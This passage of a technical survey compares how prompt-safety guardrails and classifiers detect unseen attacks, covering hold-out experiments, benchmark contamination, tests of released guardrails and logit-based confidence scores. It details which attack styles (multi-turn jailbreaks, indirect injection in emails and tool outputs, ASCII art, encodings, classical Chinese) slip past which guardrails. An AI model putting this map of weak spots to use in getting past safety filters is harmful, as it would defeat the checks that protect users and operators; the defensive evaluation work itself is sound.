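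The technique labels are another weakness. People labelled only a few hundred prompts, and BERT classifiers, one for each technique, labelled the rest with an accuracy above 80%. That figure means little for a rare technique such as ethical appeal, which makes up about 4% of the hand-assigned labels. A classifier that never assigned that label would be right about 96% of the time. Any ethical appeals missed in labelling stayed in the training data. The test set would then consist of the most typical examples, which are probably also the easiest to catch.

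Hawkins and colleagues also added altered copies of prompts to their data. They translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms. If the labelling classifiers assigned a copy to a different technique than its original, one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Copies could also inflate the 98.3% baseline if they were added before the random split.

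*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal the operator's hidden instructions. When trained on three of four attack families, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the fourth on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, so the experiment did not test a new harm topic. Each test also used only about 1,000 harmless prompts, drawn from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. Zero false alarms is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% on that pool, and the rate could be higher on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

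*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) holds out harm topics instead. It uses WildGuardMix, a public dataset that assigns a topic to each harmful prompt. The experiment removed four randomly chosen topics from training and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on all topics. The scores are F1, which combines the share of attacks flagged with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

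| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The paper concludes that the classifier learned general signs of harm rather than words specific to each topic. The disinformation result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because training still included WildGuardMix's separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm. Topics related to violence and fraud, such as cyberattacks, also stayed in training. Copyright has no closely related topic. A request for the full text of a novel looks much like a harmless question about the novel, and examples of violence or fraud don't show that it's forbidden. If the test set for each topic contains only harmful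 prompts, the fall in F1 means that the share of copyright requests caught dropped from about 77% to 45%.

### Holding out a dataset

Removing a dataset from training removes its phrasing and formatting as well as its attacks. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an IBM Research paper, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and tested them on nine others. Three of the classifiers were small language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2), and the fourth was a random forest that used only counts of single words.

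| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar datasets | Attacks caught, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% |

DeBERTa's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) implies that its false positive rate also rose, from about 0.4% to 2.9%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, which understates the change an operator would notice. The unseen datasets contained only 376 attacks. Some were role-play jailbreaks of a well-known style, so the test was probably easier than one using truly new attacks.

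Test prompts from a different dataset can also closely match training prompts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* measures the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "the". On this measure, 10.2% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset, score at least 0.9 against at least one training prompt in WildGuardMix.

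*When Benchmarks Lie* applies leave-one-dataset-out testing to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The paper also finds that some released guardrails miss most injections in outside material. Its author, Max Fomin, works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and has a commercial interest in that finding, but the datasets and code are public, so others can repeat the tests.

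Fomin trained a linear probe on a language model's activations at the last token of each user message. He merged one very small dataset into another, leaving 17, and held out each in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out. The chance that a randomly chosen attack scores below a randomly chosen harmless prompt therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models, and AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four.

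Part of this fall may come from how the paper calculates AUROC. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so they have no AUROC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also varied widely.

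| Dataset held out | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Emails, code and tables, 95% with injections | 63.1% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% |
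| Enron | Harmless business emails | 82.6% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench contain much the same type of attack, yet their results are 48 points apart. Results also vary with the language model in ways that are hard to predict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, but one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it, and one on a middle layer of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7%. On Enron, the probe flagged 17% of ordinary business emails. With Enron removed, almost all the remaining training emails contain an injection, so the probe may have learned to treat emails in general as attacks.

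Some of the misses come from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but 0.01 gave the best F1 on the pooled predictions, and the best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, and an operator can't know the best setting for an attack that hasn't appeared yet.

Fomin then held out whole categories, so that the training data contained no other dataset of the same kind.

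| Category | One dataset held out at a time | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations, so when Fomin held out one of them, the probe could still learn from the other. Removing both lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. The small changes for jailbreaks and indirect injection are not very encouraging, because accuracy was only about 70% and 62% to begin with. Training on one jailbreak dataset had hardly helped the probe with the other. Training on the other two injection datasets hurt performance on LLMail, where accuracy rose by 9.9 points when they were removed as well.

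### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with harm. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* makes shortcuts easy to use because eleven of its datasets are each entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. A classifier recognised the dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the raw activations that the main probe used, and with 96.6% accuracy from the features of a sparse autoencoder (guessing would give 5.6%). A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each number ideally corresponds to one concept.

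The single-class datasets explain only part of the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, the gap still averaged 12.5 points.

Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking how much the weight of each feature depended on any one dataset. If w is the feature's weight when the probe trains on everything, and wᵢ is its weight without dataset i, then

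retention = the lowest value of wᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature that responds to business emails has a weight of −2.0 with all the data and −0.4 without Enron. Its retention is at most 0.2, so most of its apparent connection with harmlessness came from that one dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

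Yet removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the leave-one-dataset-out AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, so the paper does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule them out as a cause either, since the probe could still identify the dataset from the remaining features.

The paper also tries seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The changes below are in percentage points under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, and all but the last are on Llama-3.1-8B.

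| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset to a second network | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each example by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
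| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The second is the most informative because it suggests that the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks. Removing those directions caused an average loss of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Individual datasets changed much more, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

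In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which were absent from training, they caught between 0% and 43% of prompts.

The lowest figures came from probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, as the harmful examples and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless ones. A probe that had learned to flag questions and pass instructions would fail in this way on AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist largely of instructions.

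To test whether the probes relied on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63–92% of the edited ones. GPT-4o then reworded the edited prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Both versions were harmless, so the change in phrasing must have caused the difference in results.

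These probes had only one source of harmful prompts, which makes shortcuts especially likely. With 17 datasets, fewer quirks of phrasing can separate all the attacks from all the harmless prompts. Wu and Wei's matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests also block such shortcuts.

### Holding out a written policy

A policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can, at least in principle, immediately apply a rule that the operator has just introduced. A classifier can't learn such a rule from more varied training data, because the rule is newer than the data. A hold-out test of policy reading leaves the policy out of training and gives it to the classifier at test time. This is easier in one respect than detecting an unforeseen attack, because someone has already described what to look for.

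In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails to judge text against policies that users write. According to the 2025 preprint, the training data has 40,000 policies, each with simulated conversations that follow or break it. A separate test set contains policies that people wrote for specific domains outside the scope of training.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to AI agents that use websites. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has about 60,000 pairs from five domains, including shopping and map sites. Each pair combines a record of an agent's actions with a rule, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". They trained a four-billion-parameter model to detect whether the actions break the rule, and they report that it stays highly accurate on domains it wasn't trained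 on.

But GPT-4o drafted the rules in every domain, and another language model supplied most of the labels by imitating human examples. When people relabelled 287 pairs, their labels matched the benchmark's 89.8% of the time. Some of the model's success on an unseen domain may come from learning patterns in the labelling model's choices, which are the same in all five domains.

Guardrails that were never trained on PolicyGuardBench do only moderately well on it. *LPG* (2026) reports an F1 of 77.9 for its own policy-reading guardrail and 77.0 for DynaGuard. Since about 42% of the pairs are violations, a guardrail that flagged every pair would have an F1 of about 60.

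*UniGuard* (2026) added policies from PolicyGuardBench to the training data of a small guardrail, which raised its score on that benchmark's test set from 64.8 to 70.3. The gains were minor on two other benchmarks with different formats, even though one of them, DynaBench, also tests whether a model can follow written policies. The paper concludes that training on written policies alone doesn't solve the problem of new formats.

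Policy-reading can fail if a model learns to ignore the policy. If every training policy bans weapons advice, a classifier can get good results by flagging weapons advice without using the policy text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which deals with images, addresses this with training pairs that show the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half of these examples right. The training set has 1,908 such pairs, along with reworded versions of the policies. For the cookery assistant, a developer could pair a request for jam with one policy that forbids preserves and another that forbids only baking.

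Reading a policy helps most with new harm topics. It helps less with new techniques, since a rule against baking doesn't describe an instruction an attacker planted on page 30 of an attachment. The operator could add a description of the technique, but only after learning that it exists.

### Why the results disagree

The catch rates in these experiments range from 0% to 100%, mostly because the experiments differ in what their test data still had in common with the training data.

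| Study | Held out | What stayed familiar | Familiar attacks | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | One technique | Main source of prompts, sometimes related techniques | 98% caught | 92–100% caught |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | One attack family | Attacker's goal, source of harmless prompts | Not compared here | 99.98% caught |
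| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | Four harm topics | Dataset, some related topics | F1 of 87–99 | F1 of 62–100 |
| Zizzo and colleagues, DeBERTa | Nine datasets | Some jailbreak styles | 96% caught | 91% caught |
| *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama-3.1-8B | One dataset | Often another dataset of the same type | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.912 |
| Wang and colleagues | All but two datasets | Only the general type of request | Over 98% accuracy | 0–43% caught |

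Classifiers did best when only the attack technique changed and the prompts came from familiar sources. They usually did worse on a new source, even when it contained a familiar type of attack. The results for jailbreaks and indirect injection in *When Benchmarks Lie* fit this pattern particularly well, because removing the rest of the category from training reduced the same probe's performance only slightly more. Plain harmful requests are an exception, because training on a closely related dataset made a large difference.

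The studies also differ in their classifiers and in how varied their training data is. Zizzo and colleagues trained DeBERTa and BERT on the same data, and on new datasets DeBERTa's catch rate fell by about five points while BERT's fell by 17. None of these experiments varies technique and source separately while keeping all else the same, including the classifier, so how much of the loss each causes is still unknown.

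A new attack on an operator's system will often be new in both technique and source, so the high scores from technique hold-outs are too optimistic as a forecast. The dataset hold-outs may be too pessimistic about false alarms. An operator can train on harmless prompts from its own users, so a company whose customers send business emails does not have to accept the 17% false positive rate that the probe had on Enron. The test closest to an operator's situation would use familiar harmless traffic and attacks from a new source. AdvGuard's test comes close to this and gives an excellent result, but only for attacks that all have the same goal.

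## Tests of released guardrails on new attacks

A hold-out experiment depends on the researcher controlling what the classifier trains on. People who test a released guardrail usually lack that control, and its developer has seldom disclosed the full training data. To get attacks that the guardrail can't have trained on, testers either write new ones or use ones that appeared after its release.

Public benchmarks are less suitable because their examples, or near copies of them, may be in a guardrail's training data, a problem called contamination. A developer may have used a benchmark's prompts as labelled examples, or the guardrail's underlying language model may have been pretrained on web pages that contain them. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark report, well-known public collections of prompt injections almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of every modern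 detector built on a language model, including the vendor's own.

### The ten-guardrail test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections: 800 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 500 ordinary messages to a chatbot. The other 145 were new, and Young labelled 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless.

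Most of the new harmful prompts present the request as professional work. In 47, the user claims to be doing research, and in 28, the request looks like company business, such as a security test. The remaining 60 include ten each of emotional pressure, direct commands to ignore the rules, elaborate fictional scenarios, borderline questions, mental health crises and openly dangerous requests.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 percentage points.

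These gaps are partly due to the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points.

Comparing detection rates on harmful prompts alone is fairer, and Young's overall figures are enough to estimate them. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767, and classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If those 49 include all ten harmless prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 new attacks (29%) and about 728 of the 800 public attacks (91%). If it flagged all ten harmless prompts by mistake, it caught 49 of the new attacks (36%) and about 718 of the public ones (90%). The table gives ranges calculated this way for six of the guardrails.

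| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
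| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B and Nemotron are real. LlamaGuard-3-8B shows no real drop despite its 26-point gap, since it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear drop either. Young suggests that this model may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, but it caught only about half of the attacks in each set and wrongly flagged or failed to classify a third of the harmless prompts.

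### Contamination or harder prompts

Young attributes the falls to the guardrails overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove this. The new prompts may simply have been harder, or Young may have labelled them by a different standard from the one the guardrails learned.

Some of the published examples support the second explanation. One borderline prompt in the harmful group is "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", which many operators would want their system to answer. In another, a customer asks to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. A shop may forbid exceptions to its returns policy, but a general-purpose guardrail would not normally have that information. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, so they applied a consistent standard, but the guardrails'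 developers may have used a different one.

Contamination also doesn't explain the results on older attacks. On average, the ten guardrails missed about 46% of a set of jailbreaks posted online in 2022 and 2023, even though these had been public for years. On the direct requests in JailbreakBench, which is also public, their miss rate was between 8% and 24%, depending on the category.

In a later benchmark, *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested guardrails on 1,100 plainly harmful requests, leaving out borderline content. The requests included 300 new ones they wrote by hand and 380 they generated with a language model. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the 1,100, missing about 56. Even if all 56 were hand-written, it would still have caught about 81% of the hand-written requests, far above its result on Young's new prompts.

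The guardrail can therefore detect harmful requests it has never encountered, provided they are stated bluntly. Its poor result in Young's test is probably due more to professional framing and disputed labels than to the prompts being unpublished. Contamination may still have raised its score on the public set. To measure that effect, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in bluntness, topic and labelling.

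How the tester runs and scores a guardrail can also affect its results. In Young's test, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses. When Waibl and colleagues ran it in its native input format, it gave a verdict on every prompt and caught 87.6% of the harmful ones. The two tests used different prompts, so the setup can't account for the whole difference, but the way Young prompted Nemotron may have caused some of its failures. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. If that label isn't counted as harmful, the guardrail's catch rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3%, and the effect could be larger for borderline prompts.

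A developer who has the training data can check for contamination directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports such a check for the guardrail of the same name. The guardrail had caught 99.6% of the attacks in a contaminated category of S-Eval, a public set of attacks, but removing that category lowered its overall catch rate only slightly, from 80.6% to 78.4%. However, removing a whole category also changes the mix of attacks, and the paper has no equivalent check for competing products.

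New prompts can also favour some guardrails over others. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their prompts with a Mistral model, and a small Mistral model then did much better than the other classifiers, catching about 97% of the harmful prompts. They suspected that it was recognising a related model's writing style. After another model paraphrased the 380 generated prompts, the small Mistral model's catch rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Such an advantage could arise even if none of the prompts were in the classifier's training data.

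### Results by attack type

An overall score doesn't show which attacks a product catches. *When Benchmarks Lie*, whose hold-out results appear above, also tested four released products on the same public datasets. They were LlamaGuard and Prompt Guard, both from Meta, and prompt injection detectors from ProtectAI and Deepset.

| | LlamaGuard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
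| Plain harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 48.5% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections caught | 27.4% | 37.3% | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Password extraction caught | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 82.4% |

LlamaGuard caught nearly all plain harmful requests but fewer than a third of jailbreaks. This helps explain its low score in Young's test, where jailbreaks made up most of the harmful prompts. ProtectAI's injection detector missed 92% of indirect injections, which are attacks planted in emails, documents and tool outputs. Deepset's injection detector caught almost every attack but also flagged four in five harmless prompts, so its catch rates are weak evidence that it can recognise attacks.

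Three of the products caught every attempt to extract a password, but this doesn't necessarily show that they generalise well. All these prompts share a system message that tells the model to protect a secret password. A detector that reacts to that message would flag every prompt in the dataset, whatever the user asked. Since the dataset is public, their developers may also have trained them on it.

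The products' formats also complicated the tests. LlamaGuard doesn't accept a separate system message, so Fomin put that text at the start of the user's first message. Neither Meta product can represent an agent's tools, which ruled out a test on injections in tool outputs. The two injection detectors received whole conversations flattened into plain text, and they might do better on the kind of input their developers intended.

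Fomin also compared Meta's LlamaGuard and Prompt Guard with the activation probe from the hold-out experiments, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the product's false positive rate. At LlamaGuard's rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections, more than twice as many as LlamaGuard. At Prompt Guard's stricter 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5%, and Prompt Guard did better on every attack type that both could be tested on except plain harmful requests. The probe was not trained on the datasets used to test it, but the products may have been.

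ProtectAI's detector is designed to catch prompt injections, so a low score on plain harmful requests may reflect its scope rather than a failure to generalise. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench. The paper interprets this as memorisation followed by a complete failure on attacks published after the detector's release. But the JailbreakBench prompts in this test are plain harmful requests with no injected instruction, and Fomin found that the detector also caught none of the plain requests in two other datasets. An injection detector that passes a direct request to the cookery assistant for a biscuit recipe is working as designed, and the operator needs another classifier to catch that request.

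Wang and colleagues' survey of jailbreak guardrails includes a test on nine attack methods from five families. The table shows the share of attacks that got past each of four guardrails that read the user's prompts. GuardReasoner is a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks from the web | 0% | 56% | 3% | 1% |
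| LLM-Fuzzer: a model varies hand-written templates | 0% | 68% | 0% | 2% |
| TAP: a model writes and refines each prompt | 94% | 46% | 6% | 7% |
| DrAttack: splits the request into parts | 94% | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| MultiJail: harmful requests in Bengali | 100% | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| ActorAttack: several turns | 99.5% | 97% | 76% | 74% |
| X-Teaming: several turns, planned by cooperating models | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% |

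Prompt Guard stopped every hand-written jailbreak and every variation LLM-Fuzzer made on a hand-written template, but almost nothing that TAP produced. Wang and colleagues put LLM-Fuzzer and TAP in the same family because both use a model to generate prompts. The results suggest that Prompt Guard had learned the wording of familiar templates, which LLM-Fuzzer keeps and TAP doesn't. WildGuard and GuardReasoner handled attacks from both tools. All four guardrails did badly on attacks spread over several turns.

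Guardrails that check the model's answers score much better in this test, partly because they get credit when the model itself refuses. An attack counts as getting past such a guardrail only if the model gives a harmful answer. With no guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average across the nine methods. With Llama Guard checking the answers, they succeeded 22.5% of the time, and with WildGuard, 15.8%.

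### Specialised guardrails and general language models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used a benchmark called BELLS to compare five guardrails on the market with several general language models acting as judges. They tested 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks and encoded versions. They kept the full dataset private so that nobody could misuse the harmful prompts or game the benchmark.

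| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

(The paper's main results appear to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The table above follows its breakdown by harm topic, in which LLM Guard catches almost no plain requests.)

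Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting a wide range of misuse requires a model with strong general abilities. The strongest of the five guardrails, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a detailed instruction. The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it produced the initial labels. The near-zero results on plain requests come from LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are mainly meant to detect jailbreaks and injections. Mariaccia and colleagues tested them on plain requests because real filters encounter all kinds of misuse. The results are a good reason not to rely on either tool alone, but they don't show how well the tools detect new jailbreaks. Better evidence is that some of the specialised systems recognised elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings such as Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits.

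Waibl and colleagues updated the comparison in 2026 with 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their update is the broadest recent test of released guardrails. For leading systems of each kind, the table shows the share of attacks caught, then the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Task | Specialised guardrail | General model |
|---|---|---|
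| Plain harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard-8B: 94.9%, 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5%, 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3%, 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5%, 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1%, 0.3% | gpt-oss-120b: 69.2%, 2.6% |

On plain harmful prompts, the best specialised guardrails have caught up with general models and are usually faster. On jailbreaks, general models strike a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In the jailbreak test, Waibl and colleagues also label ordinary requests inside jailbreak wrappers as harmless. A detector designed to flag the wrapper will get these prompts wrong, so Lakera Guard's 81.9% false alarm rate in this test doesn't show how often it would flag ordinary traffic. It flagged 20.3% of the plain harmless prompts, which is still a high rate.

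The jailbreak comparison also leaves out strong candidates such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, because Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task. The general models were compared with five dedicated jailbreak and injection detectors, so the results don't show that general models beat every specialised guardrail on jailbreaks.

Injection detectors clearly outperform general models on prompt injection, but this may overstate their ability to catch new attacks. The general models were asked whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. Both test sets were also public, and one is among the collections that *Gate AI* describes as almost certain to be in pretraining data.

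The wording of the instruction strongly affects a general model's results. Fomin tried several instructions with Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% with a plain instruction to 93% with one that cast it as a security analyst. But the security analyst instruction also led it to flag 91% of harmless emails in one dataset. Waibl and colleagues used the same short instruction for every general model. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain prompts from 74.5% to 84.5%, so their ranking probably places it too low.

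Newer or larger general models did not reliably catch more jailbreaks either. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts in the jailbreak test and caught 86.4% of attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and caught 90.5%.

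ASCII art, an old attack in which the attacker draws the letters of a request with keyboard characters, still works on nearly all of these systems. The median general model caught 10% of such prompts, and the median specialised detector caught 43%. Only two of the 19 systems caught more than half, and both also flagged most harmless requests drawn in the same way, so they seem to have been detecting the unusual format rather than harmful content.

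### From one new set to the next

A guardrail's score on one new test set does not reliably predict its score on another. ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google guardrail, scored 27.6% on Young's new prompts, slightly higher than Nemotron-Safety-8B's 24.1%. But ShieldGemma-2B caught 18.3% of the plain harmful prompts used by Waibl and colleagues, while Nemotron caught 87.6%.

How testers choose new attacks also affects the result. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Selection for success is even more direct when the attacks come from a live product's failures. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe six threats that emerged while the security company Sangfor ran its own guardrail. Three are techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, disguising it in mathematical symbols, and role-play. The other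 three are harm topics that the guardrail's training didn't cover: gambling, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and misinformation that could cause physical harm.

Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guardrail, after retraining on these threats, outperformed guardrails up to five times its size that had not been updated. Each round of retraining used about 4,000 examples of the new threat, so the comparison shows the value of updating a guardrail more than how often a fixed one catches new attacks. Other developers may also have no rule about territorial sovereignty, in which case their guardrails' misses on that topic reflect a difference in policy.

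Sangfor looks for threats that get past its guardrail, so a new attack that the guardrail already catches is unlikely to be added to the list. A test set built this way will make the guardrail look worse than it is on new attacks in general. It may still be a good sample of the attacks that cause harm, since attackers have more reason to repeat what works. To estimate the catch rate on the next new attack, an operator would need to record all new attacks as they arrive, including those the guardrail catches.

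## Confidence and energy scores as signals to reject an input

When a guardrail labels a new attack "safe", its scores may still differ from those it produces for familiar safe inputs. An operator could use that difference to reject the input as unfamiliar or send it to a stronger model, even though the label is wrong. The two best-known scores for this purpose are softmax confidence and the energy score. Both come from the classifier's logits, so they require almost no extra computation.

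### From logits to confidence and energy

A logit is the raw number that a classifier gives each class. For K classes with logits f₁ to f_K, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The energy score uses the same exponentials but keeps their total instead of dividing by it:

E(x) = −T · log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

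T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. Low confidence or high energy is taken as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Suppose the cookery assistant's classifier has the classes "cake", "bread" and "safe", and a prompt gets the logits 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The confidence is 148.4/158.5, or 0.936, and the energy is −log(158.5), or −5.066.

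At T = 1 the two scores are closely related. If f_max is the largest logit, then

log(confidence) = f_max − log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) = f_max + E(x)

In the example, 5 − 5.066 = −0.066, which is the logarithm of 0.936.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) used this relation to argue that confidence discards useful information. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so much of the difference cancels out when the two are added. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had a confidence of 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The formula implies that the largest logits were about 11.19 and 7.10, so both terms differed by about four between the pictures, and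 these differences almost entirely cancelled in the confidence score.

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, which lowers the energy once the correct class has a probability above one half. But ordinary training doesn't control the energy directly. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with how common an input is in the training data, but that holds only if the logits behave like logarithms of density, which the loss doesn't require.

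### Two-class safety classifiers

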